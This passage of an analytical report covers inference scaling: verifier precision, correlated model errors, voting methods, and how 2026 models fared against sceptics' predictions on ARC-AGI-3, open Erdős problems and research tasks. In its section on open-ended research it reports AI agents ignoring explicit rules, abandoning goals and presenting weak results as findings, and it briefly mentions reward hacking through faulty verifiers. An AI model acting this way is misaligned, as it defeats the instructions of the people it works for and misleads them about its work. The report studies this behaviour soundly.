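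Candidate answers can all agree and still be wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On three sets of questions, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set written for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier can pick out a right answer that is too rare to win a vote, but it will also let some wrong answers through. If 1% of 10,000 attempts are right, there are 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A verifier that passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will pass 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the answers that pass are right.

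In general, right answers that pass make up pt of all attempts, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)f. The share of passing answers that are right is the verifier's precision:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Reducing f from 1% to 0.1% in the example raises the precision from 50% to 91%.

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Further attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. Iyengar derives the effect on a user who submits one of the passing answers at random. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes, the chance of submitting a right answer after k attempts is

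precision × (1 − (1 − s)^k).

The next table applies this formula to the example.

| Attempts | Coverage | Right answer submitted, f = 1% | Right answer submitted, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% | 61% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 50% | 91% |

With few attempts, the imperfect verifiers do almost as well as a perfect one, but by 1,000 attempts both have reached their ceilings, and more attempts would add nothing.

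Harder problems need better verifiers. If the model is right once in 10,000 attempts, the verifier must pass no more than about one in 90,000 wrong answers for 90% of the answers it passes to be correct. This is a serious difficulty for any plan to reach AGI by sampling, because the problems that justify so many attempts are those where each attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

Combining verifiers can reduce f greatly if their errors are independent. Two independent verifiers that each accept 1% of wrong answers together accept 0.01%, which gives a precision of 99% in the example. But if the second verifier accepts the same wrong answers as the first, f stays at 1%.

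Iyengar tested this with data from eight language models that had judged another model's answers. On 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of making one call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Extra checking lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, whenever it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. It did so here, though the effect on the final answers was negligible. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, the extra calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidate answers, raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 percentage points.

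### Programs that pass the tests but are wrong

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the same ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each set's basic tests as the verifier and its much larger extended test suite to check which passing programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, from models of different strengths.

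Among programs that passed the basic tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weak models' passing programs were correct less often than single attempts by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor basic tests.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored programs with a penalty for hidden bugs. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost up to eight points, and finding no passing program scored zero. Although extra attempts carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, and a program that passes on a harder task is more likely to have a hidden bug. When the penalty for bugs was high enough, the best policy for a weak model was to make no attempts.

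Iyengar's follow-up measured f directly for 17 models on HumanEval. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a strong model's wrong programs pass more often, being nearly right, but it writes far fewer of them. If Vicuna were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, 88% of Vicuna's passing programs and 97% of GPT-4o's would be correct. But on a problem that GPT-4o solved only 1% of the time, only about 3% of its passing programs would be correct if f stayed at 31%. A test suite that is good enough for today's models may therefore be inadequate for stronger models working on harder problems.

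The effect disappeared for reward models (networks trained to score answers) once Iyengar set a separate pass mark for each model that wrote the answers. The same adjustment can't be made to a fixed test suite, because it has no adjustable pass mark.

Using a verifier is sometimes worse than using none. In a test on software repairs, filtering a single attempt through a model judge reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar therefore recommends measuring the model and verifier on a small sample of tasks with known answers before deciding how to spend the budget. A planning method that did this came within 0.8 points of the best possible choice in every setting, whereas each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.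 This approach is much harder to use on research problems, because nobody has a sample of similar problems with known answers.

### Different models make the same mistakes

A second model could catch the first one's errors if the two made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do, using the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%.

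Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this may be due to the questions. Accurate models probably fail mostly on questions with one very tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, models that know the subject will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

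Kim and colleagues also simulated using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes that it also made. It underrated better models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had failed. So even a completely consistent model can be a poor verifier for a stronger one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer about 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the group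 as a whole knew nearly every answer.

A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows why adding more voters eventually stops helping. If N voters are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' results, the share of correct votes has variance

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If ρ is 0.3, a hundred voters reduce it only about as much as three independent voters would, and a million voters do hardly any better. Choosing judges from different providers may not reduce ρ by much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that such judges were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

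*Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026), a small study, tested three open reasoning models on 15 competition problems. On one problem, all three made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756, and one model then confirmed another's wrong answer. Majority voting corrected no errors and replaced one right answer with a wrong one. The models' 90 attempts to check solutions recovered no right answers.

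These results, from slides for a 2026 workshop, are weak evidence of how common such failures are. They cover few problems, and Rathva attributes 8 of the 11 errors he classified to a 4,096-token limit that cut the models off before they finished. He also reports that 11 of the 12 runs that finished were correct, which is hard to reconcile with three completed wrong answers to one problem.

Using a mixture of models still helps somewhat. Iyengar found that adding a second small model to Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised success on the mathematics problems by 1.6 points, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if the two models failed independently.

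### A million steps without an error

Voting can be extremely effective when the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models had previously failed almost every time beyond about six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

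Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, and made a separate call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. The system discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, since these often came from confused reasoning. It kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes.

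If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of 0.1% per step and no voting, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is practically zero, as LeCun's formula predicts. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per step and raises the chance of completing the whole puzzle to 99.9%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps need only slightly more than ten times as much compute. In practice, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

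By the same formula, the method can fail when a shared wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a 40% chance at some step and a shared wrong answer has a 50% chance, the right answer wins only 34% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and 10% when it requires a lead of ten. One step in the experiment came fairly close to this and took 18 votes to settle. The wrong replies had misread which end of a list was the top of a peg, so they tried to move disk 13 instead of disk 2. With more samples, the right answer continued to pull ahead.

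Voting did fail in this way on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces must swap places along a line. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested a similar method on it, using OpenAI's o4-mini set to low effort. The model made nearly all the moves easily, but from n = 12, which takes only 168 moves, it was wrong more than half the time at a few hard steps. Extra votes did not help at those steps because they favoured the same wrong move.

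Pushkin and Abbé largely overcame this by having the model predict eight moves ahead when its votes disagreed. A wrong move can lead to a contradiction later, which gives the model a chance to notice and revise it. This allowed o4-mini to solve puzzles up to n = 13, compared with n = 11 when it took each step in isolation. The improvement came from inference compute alone, with no outside check, so an error that is consistent when a model predicts one move may not be consistent when it predicts several. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that a mixture of models might help more here than on multiple-choice questions. However, the method looks ahead only when the votes disagree, so it would still accept an error shared by every vote.

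Both puzzles had advantages that open-ended work lacks. The researchers wrote the strategy into the prompt and divided the task into steps in advance. A short description of the current position contained everything the model needed from earlier steps. Each step also had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count identical votes, and the researchers could measure the error rate on sample steps before they began. Someone looking for the cause of a disease may have none of these advantages, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to do next.

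Meyerson and colleagues call the first kind of work execution and the second insight, and they claim success only for execution. In a preliminary experiment, their system had to break multiplication problems into parts by itself, and with enough votes it solved at least 95% of problems with two six-digit numbers. This goes beyond following a given strategy but is still far from research. *InfiAgent* (2026), which presents a system for long research tasks, describes the method's use in open-ended research as limited so far. The million-step result therefore shows that errors don't have to accumulate in a long task, but it doesn't show that voting can correct blind spots.

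### What proof checkers, programs and experiments add

A judge model has usually learned from much the same text as the model it judges, so it may share misconceptions that are common in that text. The results of a proof checker, a running program or a laboratory experiment don't depend on what that text says.

A proof checker takes a proof in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects a false step however plausible it looks. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as perfect verifiers. If f is zero, the precision is 100% however small p is, and if the checker can't confirm a correct proof in time, the model only has to make more attempts. The checker's verdict on a particular proof is new information for the model, but the model could in principle have worked it out from the axioms. The checker therefore supplies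 reliable computation rather than a fact about the world. It may still approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the model mistranslates the question into the formal language.

Running a program can also provide facts. Suppose a model writes a program that treats a library function as counting from 1 when it counts from 0. Rereading the program won't expose the mistake if the model repeats the same error, but a trial run gives the wrong result and may produce an error message that identifies the line. A run can still miss a mistake if the tests are wrong. If the specification says "over 18" and the model interprets this to include people who are exactly 18, it may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests, and the program will pass. Stroebl and colleagues studied tests written by people and left open how well tests written by language models would work.

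Experiments can provide information that was never in any text, but they are imperfect verifiers too. Suppose that 1% of a model's hypotheses are true, and that an experiment confirms 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. By the precision formula, only 14% of the confirmed hypotheses are true. If scientists accept only hypotheses that pass the experiment twice, the precision rises to 72%, provided that the errors are due to chance. Unlike the errors of similar language models, chance errors in separate experiments are independent. A badly calibrated instrument would break this independence, so scientists would have to repeat the experiment with different equipment.

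Looking up evidence takes fewer resources than running an experiment, and it can reveal errors that further thinking misses. *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved evidence against each unanimous medical answer and asked the model again. Wrong answers changed 14% to 27% of the time, depending on the set of questions, and right answers changed 3% to 6% of the time. Telling the model to argue against its answer, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. This is good evidence that the new information, rather than the prompt to reconsider, changed the answers.

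Even so, most wrong answers did not change. Right answers are also much more common. At the middle of each range, 1,000 unanimous answers would include about 180 wrong ones and 820 right ones, and roughly 36 of the wrong answers and 35 of the right ones would change. A changed answer is therefore a useful sign that a person should check the case, but adopting every new answer would do little or no good.

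### Training the next model on checked answers

A developer can use checked answers to train the next model, so that the benefit of a long search carries over to later problems. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) calls this iterated distillation and amplification. The developer first amplifies a model by giving it much more inference compute than users could normally afford, then trains a new model to produce the resulting answers directly. The new model is a better starting point for the next search, and the process can repeat. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1.

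In the example where p is 1%, 500 attempts and a perfect verifier would produce a correct solution 99.3% of the time. If training on such solutions raised p to 20% on similar problems, 23 attempts would give the same coverage. The developer could spend the rest of the budget on harder problems, where p might now be 1% instead of practically zero. This lets a model go beyond its original training text, since the verifier can accept solutions that no person has written. But the model still has to solve some problems before there is anything to train on, and the new model has to learn methods that work on problems outside the training set.

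Developers also run such loops without a perfect verifier. According to *FUSE* (2026), repeated sampling with imperfect checking is now part of many training methods, including the selection of artificial training data and reinforcement learning with rubrics. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn from the consensus of their own answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training on the consensus would teach it the wrong answer.

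A verifier that rejects nearly all ordinary errors can still reinforce a misconception it shares with the model. Suppose that 20% of the model's attempts are right, 75% contain ordinary errors, and 5% contain the shared misconception. The verifier accepts every right answer, 1% of the ordinary errors, and every answer containing the misconception. In each round, the developer trains the model on the accepted answers, and the model learns to produce right and wrong answers in the same proportions as in that training data. After one round, the misconception appears in about 19% of attempts, up from 5%.

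| Share of attempts | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary errors | 75% | 3% | 0.03% |
| Shared misconception | 5% | 19% | 20% |

Accuracy improves greatly, but the misconception becomes four times as common, and nearly all the remaining errors are ones the verifier can't detect. Further rounds won't correct these errors, because the verifier accepts them and would score the model as almost perfect.

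The loss is smaller if the misconception affects only some problems, and training on other subjects might correct it. A faulty verifier can also lead to reward hacking. Stroebl and colleagues warned in 2024 that imperfect verifiers could limit the training of reasoning models for reasons like these.

A developer can look for these errors by checking a sample of the accepted answers more thoroughly, as the extended tests did for HumanEval. This may mean writing more tests for a program or running a new experiment for a scientific claim. If the only available check is the opinion of people or models with the same misconception, the sample will look fine and the error will go into the next model.

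## Have newer systems solved the kinds of task the argument said they would fail?

In 2025, three sceptics predicted what models would keep getting wrong, and developers have released several generations of models since. The predictions in the table come from Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* and Lunt's list. Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027, so the verdicts on them are provisional.

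| Prediction | Made by | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models will produce few novel results | Sotala, April 2025 | Failed in mathematics |
| Models will generalise poorly outside mathematics, programming and logic | Sotala, April 2025 | Undecided |
| Gains from reinforcement learning won't carry over to fields where checking is hard | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Undecided, with some support |
| Models will fail outside the environments they trained in | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Failed for simple games, otherwise undecided |
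| Reports of AI models innovating on their own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Failed in mathematics |
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Missed the deadline, but came true by September 2026 |
| AI will beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Lunt, 2025 | Borne out early for simple games |
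| AI won't make important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Lunt, 2025 | Failed, if mathematics counts |
| People will broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau | Lunt, 2025 | Undecided, with evidence against |
| AI won't have fully automated AI research | Lunt, 2025 | Undecided, on course |

Two of these predictions were that models would do well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its model of September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Ruthenis expected a result like this sooner, but thought it would mean little, because a model can do well on a benchmark whose problems resemble its training data. Tasks whose solutions could not have been in the training data are a better test.

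### Solving the sliding puzzle with a program

Commenters under Sotala's post reported that o1 and o3 solved his sliding puzzle by writing and running a breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on, so the first solution it finds is a shortest one. The puzzle has only 9!/3! = 60,480 possible positions, which a computer can search almost at once. o4-mini-high gave an answer of 15 moves and listed valid moves when the commenter asked for them. According to its response, a search had shown that 15 was the minimum, but it missed the simpler argument from the tiles' distances. Sotala replied that he would count anything that gives the right result as a success.

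Whether o3 overcame the blind spot or worked around it depends on which fault the puzzle had exposed. Sotala suggested several, including that the models didn't know which method to use and that their spatial reasoning was poor. o3 overcame the first fault by choosing a suitable algorithm without a hint, but it worked around the second by using a Python program to keep track of the tiles.

An evaluator could test spatial reasoning by switching off code execution. A larger board would show whether the model understands the puzzle well enough to do more than search it. For example, a five-by-five board with 22 different tiles and three gaps has over 10^24 positions, too many for a brute-force search. For most jobs, it hardly matters whether the model solves a problem by reasoning or by running code, since a human worker may use a computer too.

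Sotala said that success on his own examples would not change his mind, because models might be trained on them. But o1 was already in use when he wrote, so such training can't explain its success. His rule therefore excludes some good evidence along with the contaminated evidence.

The rule also means that a fair test has to use other tasks, chosen by someone who doesn't yet know which ones models fail. People who search for failures will find some however good the models become, and a list of failures doesn't show how often models fail. One commenter said his view depended on whether such failures persisted after late 2025, or perhaps the first half of 2026, when he expected much longer chains of thought.

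### Games without instructions

Sotala and Chollet both ask for the ability to adapt to new situations, and ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in Chollet's series, comes close to testing it. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all the games.

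When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to ARC Prize's paper. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness (the software that connects the model to the game), which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies. Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, not with the 99.9% that many reports used.

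The next table gives Astra's score and the total cost of the run at each setting for reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's context management | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
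| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The second harness preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Astra's parameters were the same on both, so it was already able to play the games it failed on the standard harness. It failed them because it had lost much of its earlier work. Someone who saw only the standard scores could easily have mistaken these failures for blind spots.

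This result partly supports Lunt, who compared a language model to someone who must stop every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else. Lunt was describing what happens between tokens, but Astra also clearly did much worse when it lost its reasoning between requests. The fix, however, was a change to the surrounding software, whereas Lunt expected serious progress to need a new architecture.

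The standard harness provides another fixed-model curve. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum lifted the score by 45 points on games that were new to the model. The total cost fell, perhaps because a model that plans its moves needs fewer of them, so more thinking before each move doesn't always mean more inference compute per game. The model also scored better with no reasoning than with low effort, which remains unexplained.

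With OpenAI's context management and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by trying moves at random. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, so its prediction failed too.

In a third set-up, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze game, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for moving guards. o3 solved the sliding puzzle in a similar way, on a smaller scale. The scores in the table come from set-ups in which Astra could not run code, so it did not get them by using a search program.

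Ruthenis wrote in 2025 that game-playing agents got stuck in loops and escaped only by accident. That is no longer true of the best systems on games like these. Lunt had expected success on unfamiliar games to come from better memory, reasoning and tool use rather than greater general intelligence. The difference between the two harnesses gives that view some support. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

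### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models on problems that nobody had solved, so no model could have memorised a solution. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. The model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check.

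Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, raised its total to 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

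One of the extra three is problem 1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4, 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n.

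Astra found this disproof during the benchmark run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's and let Astra spend more than the researchers intended. They later recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof because it had cost $405.

The repeated attempts help show which failures were bad luck. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all 10 attempts, and the other three in 4 attempts out of 10. It made 172 full attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none. More sampling helped with a few problems and made no visible difference to most.

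Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the results, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them through an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had not solved twelve of those 17 in Epoch's tests. It had made fewer than two full attempts at only seven of its unsolved conjectures, so it had failed two or more times on at least five of the twelve. Evidently, a different system, or the same one with far more compute, could solve problems that had looked out of reach in August.

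These results are strong evidence against Ruthenis's prediction about innovation. Ruthenis objected to one earlier claim because the scientists knew in advance that the problem was easy and then picked the right hypothesis from the model's output. That objection doesn't apply here, because Bloom chose problems for their difficulty and a program accepted or rejected the proofs. Lunt's exception for accidents doesn't apply either, because Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts.

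It is harder to tell whether the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous open problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts need time to judge whether this has happened. On a first look, they counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. This variety is hard to explain if the model retrieves the single closest template, though each argument may still combine familiar techniques.

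Other mathematical evidence is less systematic but supports the same conclusion. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. In November, Willison quoted the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who expects AI to open up "a whole new continent of mathematical truth". A writer on the forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She later decided that she had been wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

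AI has not solved mathematics as a whole, which was Ruthenis's condition for reconsidering the other predictions. In late October, 51 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures were still open. The benchmark also doesn't test whether AI can judge which conjectures are worth pursuing, which Ruthenis doubts. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them.

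### Research that no program can check

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from research questions without a definite answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission.

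The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had proposed directions close to those of the original researchers. They then tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dismissed them, and presented the weak negative results as findings.

Blind spots in checking don't explain this very well, because AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents sent their drafts to the AI reviewers dozens of times, and the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments to fix the faults.

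A larger inference budget would not have helped the agents, given how they behaved. Both finished with hours left and more than half of the money for model calls unspent, although they could see what remained and their instructions encouraged them to use it. They had abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

The agents also ignored explicit rules about paper length and how long to spend exploring. In 2025 Sotala complained that Claude kept asking several questions at once when told to ask exactly one. The newer failures happened over days rather than in a short conversation, but the similarity gives some support to his view that the weakness is persistent.

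Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but say the papers were plainly poor. They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026), an October post by an alignment research team, reports similarly disappointing results from a system the team built to speed up its own research. The team found it useful mainly for collecting examples of how such systems fail.

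The two studies do not establish that models now succeed where a program can check the answer and fail elsewhere, as Ruthenis predicted, because the mathematical successes in Epoch's tests were Astra's and the research failures came from older models. Sol, the only model in both studies, solved none of the Erdős conjectures either. Testing Astra on open-ended research would make the comparison fairer.

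Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Ruthenis better support. It estimates that AI systems' 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on one class of easily checked software engineering tasks than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. A gap that large within one field suggests that easy checking matters a great deal, though the easily checked tasks may differ in other ways too.

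### What caused the improvement?

Even a clear success by a new model doesn't show that inference compute was the cause. OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra's training data differ from those of earlier models, and it can spend longer on each task. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 combines the effects of all these changes, and the first score came from a different company's model.

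To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, an evaluator has to run the old and new models on the same tasks, in the same harness, at several budgets. Let S(m, C) be the score of model m with inference compute C. The total improvement is then

S(new, C₂) − S(old, C₁) = [S(new, C₁) − S(old, C₁)] + [S(new, C₂) − S(new, C₁)].

The first bracket is the gain from changing the model at the old budget, and the second is the gain from raising the new model's budget. Suppose the old model scores 5% on a small budget and 20% on a large one, while the new model scores 30% and 60%. The total gain is 55 points, of which 25 come from the model and 30 from the budget. If the evaluator raises the budget first, however, 15 points come from the budget and 40 from the model. The split depends on the order because the new model gains more from the larger budget, so the evaluator should report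 all four scores.

Brown wants evaluators to plot performance against inference compute. He discussed his essay on the subject in June on the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). He complains that the usual grid of benchmark scores ignores how long each model is allowed to think. METR takes a similar view in a July note. It considers a score at one fixed level of spending sufficient for most purposes if performance levels off early, but less useful if scores are still rising at high spending.

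The Erdős benchmark comes closer to a fair comparison than ARC-AGI-3 because every model had the same dollar budget. On problems 74 and 126, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts for under $300 each, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as Sol's, so it did not beat Sol by getting more tokens for the money. Training must account for most of the difference between the two.

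Training includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and separating their effects would require comparing versions of one pretrained model with different amounts of reinforcement learning. Usually only the developer can make that comparison for a leading model. In an essay on inference costs, Epoch AI argues that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it previously couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI also agrees with Ord that adding inference compute often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning for tasks the model can already solve that way.

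Some of the apparent gap between generations may also come from what people ask models to do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two older models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They may have been able to do this before anyone asked them to. However, whoever posed the question to them already knew that a proof existed, an advantage Astra didn't have.

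Epoch made its additional Erdős attempts only with Astra, so nobody knows how the older models would do with the same larger budgets. If Sol solved several of the conjectures with $220,000, inference compute would explain much of Astra's success on five of them. If Sol still solved none, the improvement would have to come mainly from training.

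## What does the argument imply for forecasts of AGI?

Most forecasters extend a trend across successive models. Few assume that a developer will stop training new models and run an existing one for longer. If blind spots limit what a single trained model can do, that limit may never appear in the trend, because the developer releases a new model before anyone reaches the limit of the old one.

### The time-horizon trend

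The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors introduced in March 2025. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how time horizons are measured. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time, and METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the time a person needs. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so only connected work can lengthen the horizon.

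METR chooses suitable software for each model and checks that the model had enough tokens. Each new point on the chart therefore reflects both better training and any extra inference compute the model can use.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without any chain of thought. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and this no-chain-of-thought horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. METR's horizon has recently doubled about three times a year. If the two measures were comparable, one of those three doublings would come from better answers without chain of thought, and the other two from using more tokens or using them better. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide. Models also learn to use tokens well through training, so the two extra doublings don't show how much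 a fixed model would gain from running longer.

Estimates of the doubling time vary widely. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and calculated the trend over several periods. Since May, the tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

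The next table shows how much the choice of trend matters. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year takes about 5.6 doublings.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 years |
| January 2026, full series | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.0 years |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 2.0 years |
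| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.4 years |
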